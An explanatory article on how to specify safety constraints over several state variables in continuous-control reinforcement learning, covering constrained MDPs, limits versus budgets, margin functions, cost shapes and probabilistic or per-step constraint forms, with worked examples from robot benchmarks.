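# Specifying safety constraints over several state variables in continuous-control reinforcement learning

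## What must be specified to keep state variables within limits?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. In continuous control, the agent's actions are quantities that can vary smoothly, such as the torque at a robot's joint or the target temperature of a chemical reactor. Some of the quantities that describe the system have to stay within bounds, because an arm that swings too fast can injure someone and a motor that runs too hot burns out. Before training can respect these bounds, a designer has to specify them numerically, which takes several decisions.

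### A car on a line

Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set an agent to drive a simulated car along a straight line, and the example is small enough to work through by hand. Two numbers describe the car at any moment, its position x and its speed v. Together they make up the *state*; each of them is a *state variable*. Time moves in steps of 0.1. At each step the agent picks an *action*, here an acceleration a anywhere between −1 and 1, and the state changes by two equations:

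new x = x + 0.1·v + 0.005·a

new v = v + 0.1·a

The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action from the state. "Full throttle until arrival" is a policy, and so is "accelerate to speed 1, then hold it". A policy may also be random, assigning a probability to each action. In most current work, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network.

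After each step the agent receives a single number, the *reward*. The car loses 10 per step and gains 370 on reaching x = 2.5, so a quick trip scores better than a slow one. A run, called an *episode*, ends on arrival or after 400 steps, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. In tasks with no natural end, this sum could grow without bound. *Discounting* is usually used to prevent this. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that a reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Since chance may affect the starting state, the system's behaviour or the policy, the agent maximises the expected return, J_R(π).

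Now add a speed limit of 1. From rest at full throttle, the car reaches speed 1 after ten steps, at x = 0.5. If it keeps accelerating it passes the goal on step 23, at speed 2.3. If it holds speed 1 it arrives on step 30. Those seven extra steps cost 70 in reward, so an agent trained on travel time alone will learn to speed. (Armengol Urpí and colleagues discourage this with a fine that strikes at random, on about a fifth of the speeding steps, and some agents learn to ignore it.)

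### The designer's choices

Turning "don't speed" into something a learning algorithm can use involves several separate choices, which papers often run together.

The designer first picks the variables to watch and sets a limit for each. For the car, v has a limit of 1 and x is left free. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of test tasks, does the same for simulated robots. Its four-legged Ant has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second at the easiest level, the speed it reaches when unconstrained, and 1.31 at the hardest.

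The designer then has to combine the limits into an unsafe region, the set of states that count as violations. With one limit, the region is every state with v > 1, whatever the value of x. With two limits, the designer has to choose between "or" and "and". CRAX uses "or" for the two-legged Walker2d, ending the episode if either the height or the angle of its torso leaves its permitted range. A speed limit outside a school uses "and", since a car is in violation only if it is above the limit and on that stretch of road.

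The specification must also define the cost of a violation, a signal separate from the reward. The cost can be 0 or 1 at each step, or it can grow with severity, and CRAX offers both for speed. The choice affects which behaviour is rated worse. On the full-throttle run, the car spends 13 steps above the limit, at speeds from 1.1 to 2.3. A 0-or-1 cost totals 13, and a cost equal to the excess speed totals 9.1. A car that stayed at 1.1 for 13 steps would also score 13 on the first measure, but only 1.3 on the second. The 0-or-1 cost is therefore a poor fit if the concern is high-speed crashes, because it ignores how far the car exceeds the limit.

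Then the designer sets a budget, the most cost a policy may accumulate. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. With a 0-or-1 cost and episodes of 1,000 steps, this permits violations in just under 2.5% of steps on average. The same budget would not constrain the car, which can reach its goal at full throttle with a total cost of 13.

The designer must also choose how to apply the rule during training. The designer can subtract the cost from the reward, give the algorithm a constraint to satisfy, end the episode at the first violation, or add a filter that corrects dangerous actions before they reach the motors. The same specification of limits and costs can be used with any of these methods.

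### Two things called "threshold"

A limit applies to a state variable and is expressed in that variable's units, such as metres per second. A budget applies to a policy and caps its accumulated cost. Halving the Ant's speed limit puts more speeds over the limit, while halving its budget reduces the time it may spend over the same limit.

The literature uses "threshold" both for the value a state variable must not cross and for the accumulated cost a policy may incur. From here on, *limit* always means the first and *budget* the second. In one short passage, Tomilin and colleagues use "cost threshold" for both the Ant's limit of 2.62 metres per second and the budget of 25. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, calls the budget "the safety threshold or the cost limit". *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026)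 calls the total a "safety budget" and uses "threshold" for a bound on the cost of a single step. When reading these papers, checking the units of each threshold can help identify which meaning is intended.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which most papers trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the elements already described: states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. The car meets this condition because its position x and velocity v together determine what each acceleration will do, which position alone would not.

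A CMDP adds K cost functions, C_1 to C_K, and a budget d_k for each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected accumulated cost J_Ck(π) exactly as one defines the expected return, with the cost in place of the reward. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1 to K

A policy that meets all K inequalities is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. For the car, K is 1 and the cost is 1 whenever v > 1. If costs are not discounted, a budget of 0 gives the 30-step trip, and any budget of 13 or more gives full throttle, as if there were no limit.

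Discounting changes how strict a cost budget is. With γ = 0.99, a policy that violates its limit at every step accumulates a discounted cost of 100, so a budget of 25 would rule out only policies that violate the limit quite persistently. Without discounting, over 1,000 steps, the same budget allows violations at only 2.5% of steps, as above. Papers often mix the two measures. Tomilin and colleagues define the cost with discounting and then judge their trained policies on the undiscounted sum per episode. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes a similar practice with returns, where practitioners commonly set out to optimise the undiscounted sum but use discount factors when they estimate values.

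The inequality also concerns an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it even if a few episodes violate the limits badly, as long as most do not. Stricter alternatives bound the probability of a violation or apply a bound at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common forms in all in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why not just subtract penalties?

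The obvious alternative keeps a single reward and subtracts each cost from it, multiplied by a weight w_k. If rewards and costs share a discount factor, the agent then maximises

J_R(π) − w_1·J_C1(π) − … − w_K·J_CK(π)

Each weight sets how much reward offsets a violation, but the formula no longer includes the budgets. A designer who will tolerate five speeding steps per trip cannot specify that limit directly, and has to guess a weight, train an agent, count its violations and guess again.

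*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. It has 18 constrained tasks and nine unconstrained ones for debugging. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed constrained learning as the standard way to specify safety, without backing any one algorithm. Their main complaint about fixed penalty weights was that no one can check before training whether a weight matches the safety requirement. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too large a one may give an agent that learns nothing. A fixed weight also doesn't specify what behaviour is acceptable during training, when a real robot could already be doing damage. Safety requirements also tend to have a point at which they are met, beyond which a lower cost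 is of no practical use. A budget expresses that point directly, whereas a fixed weight keeps rewarding reductions beyond it.

There is also a more technical objection to using weights. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 20 more reward than the slow one but always incurs 10 units of cost, while the slow one incurs none, and the budget is an average of 5 per trip. The best feasible policy takes the fast route on a randomly chosen half of trips. If the weight on cost is below 2, the agent does best by always taking the fast route, and if it is above 2, by always taking the slow one. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two scores the same, including those that exceed the budget. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls this the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but a CMDP may not, so even the best weights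 generally fail to reproduce the constrained solution. The exception is a budget close to the lowest or highest attainable value, where one signal dominates. Few safety engineers would want a robot that decides at random whether to take risks, so the fallacy may matter less in practice than the difficulty of finding the weights.

Sutton and Barto's chapter states the "reward hypothesis", that whatever we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, and constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) can violate two of them.

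Ray and colleagues also considered the strongest objection to their proposal, that someone still has to write the cost functions, and a mistake in them produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. They answered that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that a cost for striking a person should carry over from one job to the next, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. In the first half of that answer, they more or less conceded the point. A separate cost makes a safety requirement easier to state and check, but the requirement itself can still be wrong.

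Constraints do have the real advantage of being easier to state, though. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that, for video game characters, tuning a single reward scaled badly as the desired behaviour grew more complex. They instead let the designer state directly how often each event should occur.

Recent work still bounds the expected accumulated cost. Tomilin and colleagues (2026) chose this approach for its popularity, describing it as the most widely adopted, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it too. Popularity is a reasonable basis for choosing a benchmark's formulation, but it does little to help an engineer decide whether an average is the right thing to bound.

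### From one variable to several

With one variable, a designer can draw the unsafe region on a ruler. Several continuous variables cause three kinds of trouble.

The first difficulty is the number of states. If each variable is divided into ten bands, the car has 100 cells, few enough to mark safe or unsafe one at a time. Twenty variables make 10^20 cells. The humanoid robot in CRAX gives its agent 376 numbers at every step. Many of these overlap, but the robot still has too many states to list. The designer therefore has to define the safe region with a formula, and the agent has to act in states it has never visited, relying on what its network learned from others. Achiam and colleagues call exact solutions intractable for large or continuous problems, so their method searches among neural-network policies.

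When costs measure severity and are added together, the designer must also decide how to compare violations in different units, such as 0.1 metres above a height limit and 0.1 metres per second above a speed limit. In the CRAX task where a humanoid must crouch under a low ceiling, the cost formula divides the excess height by a scale that someone had to choose. Ray and colleagues avoided this comparison in their experiments by assigning a cost of 1 to any step with a violation, whatever its source, and setting a single budget for the total. This removes the units, but it also discards information about the violations. A step that breaks two limits has the same cost as a step that breaks one, and a policy may use its whole budget on the most dangerous kind of violation. Separate costs with separate budgets keep this information but require the designer to choose more numbers.

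Lastly, the dynamics tie the variables together. In the car's equations, an acceleration of 1 changes the speed by 0.1 in one step but contributes only 0.005 to the position, so the agent controls position almost entirely through speed. If a wall stood at x = 3, the agent would have to reduce v some steps before reaching it, while x was still well within its limit. Choosing a sensible limit for each variable separately therefore does not settle which states are safe.

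## How is an unsafe region defined over several variables?

The simplest region over several variables is a box. Each state variable has its own interval, and a state is safe if every variable lies inside its interval. Tomilin and colleagues use a box to decide when the two-legged robot Walker2d has lost its balance. Its torso must stay between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and tilt by less than 1 radian (about 57 degrees). The one-legged Hopper must keep its torso above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright.

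A box is easy to write and check, but it limits each variable independently. Walker2d, for example, may tilt by 0.9 radians at any height in its range, whether it is standing tall or half collapsed. Many safety rules need the limit on one variable to depend on the values of others.

### Rules that do not fit in a box

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated control tasks with the complications of real machines added, such as delays and faulty sensors. Each of the suite's four robots has a list of constraints meant to stop it from harming itself. These short lists cover most of the forms a constraint can take.

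| Robot | Conditions that must hold |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole (a cart on a track that balances a pole) | Cart between two points on the track; cart acceleration below a maximum; pole either away from upright or turning slowly |
| Walker (two legs) | Each joint angle in its own interval; fastest joint below a speed limit; torso upright; no dangerous fall |
| Quadruped | Each joint angle in its own interval; fastest joint below a speed limit; torso upright; force on the feet below a maximum |
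| Humanoid | Each joint angle in its own interval; fastest joint below a speed limit; torso upright; forces on head and torso each below their own maximum; force on the feet below a maximum |

The joint-speed rule compares the fastest joint's speed with a single limit. This is still a box, with the same interval for every joint, but the designer chooses one number instead of twenty. The rule suits a robot whose joints are much alike. If the wrist can safely turn faster than the shoulder, the designer has to hold the wrist to the shoulder's limit or give each joint its own limit, as the suite does for angles. The "upright" condition is lenient because it requires only that the torso's axis point above the horizontal, so a robot leaning 80 degrees from vertical still passes.

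The cart-pole has the most interesting rule. In the swing-up task the pole starts out hanging down, and the cart has to swing it up and then balance it. Speed is dangerous near the top, where the pole is supposed to be still, but the agent needs speed lower down. A one-metre pole with its weight at the tip must pass the bottom at about 6.3 radians per second to coast all the way up. A flat limit of 1 radian per second would get in the way of the task itself. The suite therefore limits the angular velocity only near upright. With θ for the pole's angle from upright and ω for its angular velocity, a state is safe if

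|θ| > θ_L or ω < ω_L

where θ_L marks the edge of the zone near upright and ω_L is the speed limit inside it. The school speed limit mentioned earlier has the same form: a driver complies by being slow or by being on some other road.

The printed formula also appears to contain a mistake. It puts no absolute value around ω, so a pole that swings through upright at −6 radians per second satisfies the rule, because −6 is less than any positive limit. The acceleration limit also lacks an absolute value, so it restricts the cart in only one direction. Whether or not the suite's code repeats the omission, the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice because it lowers the agent's recorded violation count.

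For some unsafe regions, the permitted range of one variable changes continuously with the value of another. In CRAX's Reach task, a flat two-link arm must touch a target without passing over hazards on the table. The simulator checks a set of points along both links and assigns a cost if a hazard covers any of them. The hazards have simple outlines on the table, but the unsafe region has a curved boundary when plotted against the two joint angles, because the forearm's position depends on both. A shoulder angle of 30 degrees may be safe with the elbow bent but unsafe with it straight. Separate limits on each joint angle therefore can't exclude this region without also forbidding many harmless postures.

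A coupled boundary is easier to compute for the car on a line. Suppose again that there is a wall at x = 3. Braking at full strength from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so a designer might require x + v²/2 ≤ 3. The car may then be at most at x = 2.5 at speed 1, but only at x = 1.0 at speed 2. Any box that fits inside this region excludes some safe states. For example, the box with x up to 2.5 and v up to 1 forbids speed 2 at x = 0.5, where the car could still stop before the wall.

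### Limits on the robot and objects around it

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, defines unsafe regions by things in the robot's surroundings. It offers eight types of constraint. Five come from Safety Gym: hazard zones on the ground, vases, pillars, buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three new ones are floating spherical hazards, "ghosts" that drift slowly toward the robot along the ground, and floating ghosts.

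Zhao and colleagues sort these by whether the robot can pass through them, whether they move, and whether they occupy two dimensions or three. The first property matters most for specification. A solid pillar enforces part of its own rule, since the robot can't go any further. A zone that the robot can enter freely does nothing except record a cost, so the cost has to do all the work. (The text describes the floating hazards as zones the robot can enter. The paper's summary table marks them the other way, apparently because two of its rows changed places.)

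The unsafe region for ghosts, which are moving hazards, is fixed over time if the state includes the ghost's position. The rule that the distance between robot and ghost must exceed some radius defines a fixed region over the coordinates of both. The region is strongly coupled, since whether a robot's position is safe depends on where the ghost is. When Zhao and colleagues replaced eight stationary hazards with eight ghosts and kept the cost rule the same, the cost of an agent trained to ignore constraints rose for every robot they tried.

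CRAX has five types of constraint, and they cover both the surroundings and the robot's own body:

- hazards, with a cost for colliding with a solid obstacle or for entering a zone
- boundaries, with a cost for leaving the permitted area
- a speed limit
- a height limit
- a ban on certain feet touching the ground

Zhao and colleagues write that GUARD's eight options "comprehensively cover the safety requirements encountered in real-world applications". That is hard to accept, since none of them limits a joint angle, a speed or a force. CRAX adds limits on speed and height, but neither benchmark includes the 2020 suite's limits on joint angle and force, which an engineer with a real arm would want early on. Good results on GUARD show that an algorithm can steer around objects, but not that it can keep twenty joints within their intervals while doing useful work.

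### From rules to margins

A margin function h measures how close a state is to the boundary of the safe region, whereas a true-or-false rule only separates safe states from unsafe ones. Its value is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. For the car's speed limit, h = 1 − v. An interval gives two margins, one for each end.

The designer combines several rules into one margin by translating their logic into arithmetic. If the state must satisfy both of two rules, the combined margin is the smaller of their margins, which is positive only when both are. If satisfying either rule is enough, the combined margin is the larger. Reversing the sign of a rule's margin negates the rule. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) sets out this translation, and *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex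 Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) adds that these three operations are enough to build any logical rule.

The words "and" and "or" swap places depending on whether one describes safety or violation. Walker2d's rule is an OR of violations, which makes it an AND of safe conditions, so its margin is a minimum. The cart-pole rule is an OR of safe conditions, and its margin (with the absolute value restored) is

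h = max(|θ| − θ_L, ω_L − |ω|)

For example, the speed limit could be 1 radian per second within 0.2 radians of upright. A pole 3 radians from upright and turning at 6 radians per second has margins of 2.8 and −5. The maximum is 2.8, which correctly marks the state as safe. At the same speed but 0.1 radians from upright, the margins are −0.1 and −5, so the maximum is negative and the state is a violation.

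Avoiding an obstacle also combines conditions with OR. Molnar and Ames consider a robot that must get past a rectangular block. They enlarge the block to allow for the robot's size, so the robot is safe if its centre is left of, right of, above, or below the enlarged block. Each side gives one margin, and the maximum of the four is positive everywhere outside the enlarged block.

Some rules fall between AND and OR because they require at least r of p conditions to hold. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies such rules. One of its examples is a surveillance task in which enough drones, no matter which, must remain over a sensitive area. Such a rule gets long quickly when written with ANDs and ORs, since "at least 7 of 10" covers 176 combinations. Sorting the ten margins avoids this, because the rule holds exactly when the seventh largest is not negative.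 In general, the rule depends on the rth largest margin, which is the minimum when r = p (AND) and the maximum when r = 1 (OR).

### Units as hidden weights

Suppose a cart is 1.7 metres from the centre of its track, with a limit of 2.0, and its nearly upright pole is turning at 0.8 radians per second, with a limit of 1.0. Both limits must hold, so the combined margin is the smaller of the two margins. The raw margins are 0.3 for position and 0.2 for angular velocity, so velocity looks more urgent. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.15 for position and 0.2 for velocity, so position now looks more urgent, even though the cart and pole are in the same state.

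Measuring angles in degrees would also reverse the order, since 0.2 radians per second is about 11.5 degrees per second. Comparing raw margins implicitly treats one metre as equivalent to one radian per second.

The scaling of the margins does not matter if the designer only checks whether the smallest margin is positive. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the safe region stays the same in any units. Scaling matters once the size of the margin affects what the agent does or learns, for instance when the cost grows with the depth of a violation. Suppose the limits are 2 metres for the cart's position and 1 radian per second for the pole's angular velocity. If the cart reaches 2.1 metres and the pole reaches 1.1 radians per second, each exceeds its limit by 0.1 in its own units. Dividing each excess by its limit makes the velocity violation count twice as much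 as the position violation.

Molnar and Ames recommend rescaling margins that have different physical meanings and sizes, mainly to keep the numerical calculations well behaved. One function they suggest is the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any margin into the range from −1 to 1. This doesn't determine which variable should count for more, because applying the same increasing function to every margin preserves their order. Velocity therefore still ranks ahead of position here.

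One weakness of dividing by the limit is that the result depends on where the scale starts. A motor at 70 °C with a limit of 80 °C has a margin of 12.5% of the limit. In kelvins, the same motor's margin is less than 3%. If the permitted interval has two ends, dividing by its width avoids this problem. For the cart, with symmetric limits, the margins become 0.075 and 0.1, so position is still more urgent.

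However, this kind of rescaling doesn't account for how bad a violation would be. If hitting the end of the track breaks the cart but an overspeeding pole only wobbles, the designer has to build that difference into the scale. A scale based on damage would be better than one based on percentages, but the designer would need to know how much damage each violation would cause.

### Smoothing the corners

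Minimum and maximum describe the region exactly, but they have corners. If the smallest margin switches from position to velocity as the cart moves, the direction that improves the combined margin changes abruptly, and so does the output of a controller that follows it. Molnar and Ames simulated the rectangular block with the exact maximum, and the commanded velocity changed abruptly at the corner, a change that real motors may struggle to reproduce. A function without corners also suits methods that rely on derivatives.

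The usual replacement for the minimum of n margins is the smooth minimum

h = −(1/k) log Σ exp(−k·h_i)

where log is the natural logarithm and k is a positive number that the designer chooses. Because of the exponentials, the smallest margin contributes the most to the sum. For the cart's margins of 0.15 and 0.2, k = 10 gives 0.103, and k = 100 gives 0.1499, almost exactly the true minimum.

The error always falls on the safe side, and a short argument shows why. Let m be the smallest margin. The largest term in the sum is exp(−k·m), so the sum is at least that term and at most n times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by −k gives

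m − log(n)/k ≤ h ≤ m

The smooth minimum is therefore never larger than the true one, so if it is positive, every margin is positive. However, it also rejects some safe states near the boundary, and it rejects more of them as the number of variables grows. For a robot with twenty joints, a speed limit on each, margins divided by their limits and k = 10, the smooth minimum can be lower than the true one by as much as log(20)/10, or about 0.3. The formula then rejects a state in which all the joints are running at just over 70% of their limits. A larger k shrinks this gap but brings back the sharp corner.

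With smoothing, the choice of units changes the unsafe region itself. Suppose the cart is 0.05 metres from its position limit and the pole is 0.05 radians per second from its velocity limit. With k = 10, the smooth minimum is −0.019, so the state counts as unsafe. If position is measured in centimetres instead, the margins become 5 and 0.05. The position term then nearly vanishes from the sum, so the smooth minimum is 0.05 and the same state counts as safe.

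The choice of units also implicitly weights the variables, and these weights can be calculated for the smooth minimum. When the state changes slightly, the smooth minimum changes by a weighted average of the changes in the margins. Molnar and Ames give the weights as exp(−k(h_i − h)), which add up to 1. With k = 10, the velocity has a weight of 73% when the raw margins of 0.3 and 0.2 are used, but only 38% when the margins are divided by their limits.

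The matching smooth maximum, (1/k) log Σ exp(k·h_i), errs in the other direction. By the same argument, it lies between the true maximum and the true maximum plus log(n)/k, so it can be positive when every margin is negative. If the pole is 0.05 radians inside its forbidden zone and moving 0.05 radians per second over the limit there, both margins are −0.05. With k = 10, the smooth maximum is then +0.019, so the formula classifies a violation as safe.

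Subtracting log(n)/k corrects this, and in the pole's case it restores −0.05 exactly. The full shift is often larger than necessary. The rectangular block has four sides, but only two meet at any corner, so Molnar and Ames subtracted log(2)/k instead of log(4)/k. The resulting boundary followed the true corners closely, and in simulation the robot reached its goal without hitting the block. The smaller shift slightly weakens the guarantee, because at a corner the two far sides still add a small amount to the sum.

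When a rule nests ANDs inside ORs, the errors from smoothing each layer add up, and the shift has to cover every layer that contains an OR. For rules that only count how many conditions hold, Ong and colleagues sort the margins and place a separate condition on each, which preserves the exact region without smoothing.

### Zero-or-one costs and graded costs

Both costs described earlier can be computed from a margin h. The 0-or-1 cost is 1 whenever h is negative, and the simplest cost graded by severity is max(0, −h), called a hinge. All the constraints in the Real-World RL suite are true or false. CRAX uses a 0-or-1 cost for speed by default and a hinge for height.

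The two costs give a learner different information. Suppose the car is travelling at 2.3, with a limit of 1, and brakes for one step, which slows it to 2.2. The hinge cost drops from 1.3 to 1.2, but the 0-or-1 cost doesn't change because the car is still speeding. A learner with a 0-or-1 cost can still discover that braking helps, because learning algorithms evaluate an action by the costs that accumulate afterwards, and a car that brakes sooner spends fewer steps above the limit. But while the hinge cost falls with every step of braking, the 0-or-1 cost falls only after thirteen steps of full braking, a sequence that an agent trying actions at random will rarely produce.

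A 0-or-1 cost ignores severity, so an agent with a budget of five speeding steps does best to drive at full throttle during them. A hinge cost, which grows linearly with the excess over the limit, removes that incentive but assigns the same total cost to ten steps at 0.1 over the limit as to one step at 1.0 over. This is probably wrong for a speed limit, since the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed.

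Squaring the excess makes deep violations count for more. CRAX does this in its Pathway task, where a walking robot must avoid stepping into marked zones. A foot at the centre of a zone counts four times as much as a foot halfway in. The formula uses only the deepest foot in each zone, then adds the results across zones.

The drawback of squaring is that the cost is almost flat just past the limit. If the designer subtracts a squared cost from the reward, and more speed always earns more reward, the best policy will exceed the limit slightly, whatever the weight. With a plain hinge, a large enough weight can keep the agent at the limit. Both conclusions come from the formulas, but an actual learning algorithm may not find the best policy under either cost.

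The choice of cost also changes what a budget means. With a 0-or-1 cost, CRAX's budget of 25 is a number of unsafe steps. With a hinge cost and a weight of 1, the same budget would let the Ant robot exceed its speed limit by 0.025 metres per second for all 1,000 steps of an episode or, at the hardest level, run at twice its limit for about 19 steps. A budget in metres per second, summed over steps, is harder to interpret than a number of steps, and harder still when the cost also includes violations of a height limit.

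Benchmarks nevertheless often combine different kinds of violations into one cost. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) includes a task called Run, in which a robot runs down an avenue and incurs a cost for crossing the side boundaries or going too fast. The task uses a single cost for both, and Gronauer leaves separate cost signals to future work because they make training more complex. A four-legged robot trained without constraints accumulated about 39 times the cost limit of 25, or roughly one unit per step of a 1,000-step episode. It was clearly breaking some rule at nearly every step, but the total does not show whether it was going too fast or crossing the boundaries.

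At every step, the suite by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues reports a separate true-or-false value for each constraint, and the agent can also receive these values as part of its observations. In their cart-pole test, with an agent that ignored the constraints, these values showed that the cart broke its position and acceleration limits more often while it was moving back and forth to swing the pole up. This gives a designer reason to check whether the track is long enough, or the acceleration limit realistic, for a swing-up.

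## Must a limit hold on average, with high probability or at every step?

A cost function scores a single step, but an episode has many steps, and episodes differ by chance. The designer therefore also has to decide how to combine violations over time and how much weight to give bad episodes, because two policies with the same average cost can do very different amounts of harm.

### The main forms

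Let c_t be the cost at step t and Z the undiscounted total cost of an episode. E stands for an average over episodes and P for a probability. "Almost surely" means with probability 1.

| Form | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total | E[Z] ≤ d |
| CVaR of the total | CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d |
| Total, almost surely | P(Z ≤ d) = 1 |
| Probability of any violation | P(c_t > 0 at some step) ≤ δ |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ b_t for every t |
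| Each step, almost surely | P(c_t ≤ b_t) = 1 for every t |

The expected total is the CMDP constraint from earlier. The last row is the strict version of a state-wise constraint, one that applies at every time step. Its bound b_t can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues define all of these forms except CVaR. (They count seven because they list 0-or-1 costs and constant per-step bounds separately.)

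CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst share α of episodes. Suppose nine episodes in ten have no cost and the tenth has a cost of 60. The expected total is 6, the CVaR at 10% is 60, and the CVaR at 20% is 30. At 100%, CVaR equals the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst total that can occur. (Risk-averse agents apply the same measure to their returns.)

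### Equal averages, unequal harm

Two very different policies can both average exactly 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, the budget used earlier. A steady policy violates its limit on 25 randomly placed steps in every episode. An erratic policy has no violations in 39 episodes out of 40 and violates the limit at every step of the remaining one.

| | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 25 | 25 |
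| Chance of violation at any given step | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Episodes with a violation | 100% | 2.5% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Worst total | 25 | 1,000 |

Bounding the expected cost at each step doesn't distinguish these policies, because it also averages over episodes. A bound on the probability of any violation favours the erratic policy, and a bound on CVaR favours the steady one. To choose between these bounds, the designer has to know how the harm comes about. If a single violation can be a disaster, such as an arm striking a person, the steady policy is much worse, because it takes that risk in every episode. If harm builds up, as when a motor overheats, 25 scattered steps may do nothing while 1,000 in a row burn the motor out.

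### Which forms imply which

If the total cost stays within d in every episode, its CVaR and average are also at most d. If the CVaR at 10% is at most d, no more than 10% of episodes exceed d. A small enough budget on the average also keeps the CVaR within d. Since costs are never negative, the CVaR at 10% is at most ten times the average, so an expected total of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25.

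An expected total can also bound the probability of any violation. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their chances. With a 0-or-1 cost, this gives

P(violation at some step) ≤ P(violation at step 1) + P(violation at step 2) + … = E[Z]

A budget of δ on the expected total therefore keeps the probability of any violation below δ. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because it also rules out some policies that meet the original requirement. For a 1% risk per episode, the budget has to be 0.01, 2,500 times smaller than the usual 25.

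Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, require the probability of being safe, averaged over the N steps of an episode, to be at least 1 − δ/N. For a 1% risk (δ = 0.01) over 1,000 steps, that is again 99.999%. They use the average because an agent that doesn't know the system's transition probabilities can estimate its chance of a violation-free episode but has no straightforward way to improve it. The average has the same mathematical form as a return, so ordinary learning algorithms can optimize it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead constrains the probability of a violation-free episode directly and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for it during training.

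The approximation is worst when violations come in long runs. Suppose a walking robot stays down for 500 steps after a fall, and each of those steps counts as a violation. A limit of 0.01 on the expected total then permits one fall in 50,000 episodes, although the designer would have accepted one in 100. Counting only the first violation in each episode fixes this, because the total is then 0 or 1 and its expectation is exactly the probability of any violation. The agent's state must then include a flag for whether a violation has already occurred, since that determines whether a new one counts.

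Tasks with no natural end bring discounting back, and the guarantee then stops at some finite time, as Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge. A violation at time T adds only γ^T to the discounted total, so keeping the risk up to time T below δ requires a discounted total of at most δ·γ^T. For a 1% risk and γ = 0.99, this budget is about 0.0037 when T is 100 but only 0.0000004 when T is 1,000. (This is the 2019 formula. The one that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues print in 2021 allows more violation as T grows, which can't be right.)

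Wachi and colleagues also turn a constraint on the total into a rule for each step, by tracking how much of the budget remains. An agent that may speed for five steps per trip starts with a budget of 5 and loses 1 for each speeding step. No step may use more than what remains, so the agent may not speed again after its fifth speeding step. If the remaining budget is added to the state, a cap on the total in every episode becomes an ordinary state-wise constraint.

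They apply the same idea to the expected total, using the average remaining budget, but it is less useful here because that average depends on the policy, so the designer can't write the per-step bounds down in advance. In a two-step episode with a budget of 1, for example, one policy might violate its limit only at the first step and another only at the second. Both are within the budget, but any fixed per-step bounds loose enough to admit both would also admit a policy that violates the limit at both steps.

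### One budget or several?

With several state variables, the designer can pool their costs under one budget or give each its own. Consider an arm with limits on joint speed, joint angle, contact force and motor temperature. A pooled budget of 25 requires

J_C1(π) + J_C2(π) + J_C3(π) + J_C4(π) ≤ 25

The agent will tend to use the 25 allowed violations wherever they earn the most reward. If pressing too hard finishes the job sooner than moving too fast does, the agent may break the force limit all 25 times, however dangerous that is.

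Four separate budgets of 6.25 would prevent it, and any policy that meets them also meets the pooled budget. But they require more numbers, and they stop the agent from using spare temperature allowance for a little extra speed, even where no one would object. A designer can also combine the two, with a pooled budget for everything and a separate, smaller one for force.

Paternain and colleagues give each safe set its own permitted risk δ_i. To bound the joint risk, the chance that at least one limit is violated, a designer can apply Boole's inequality across variables as well as across steps. In this use it is usually called the *union bound*. The separate risks need to add up to no more than the permitted joint risk, so splitting a joint risk of 1% equally over four variables gives 0.25% each.

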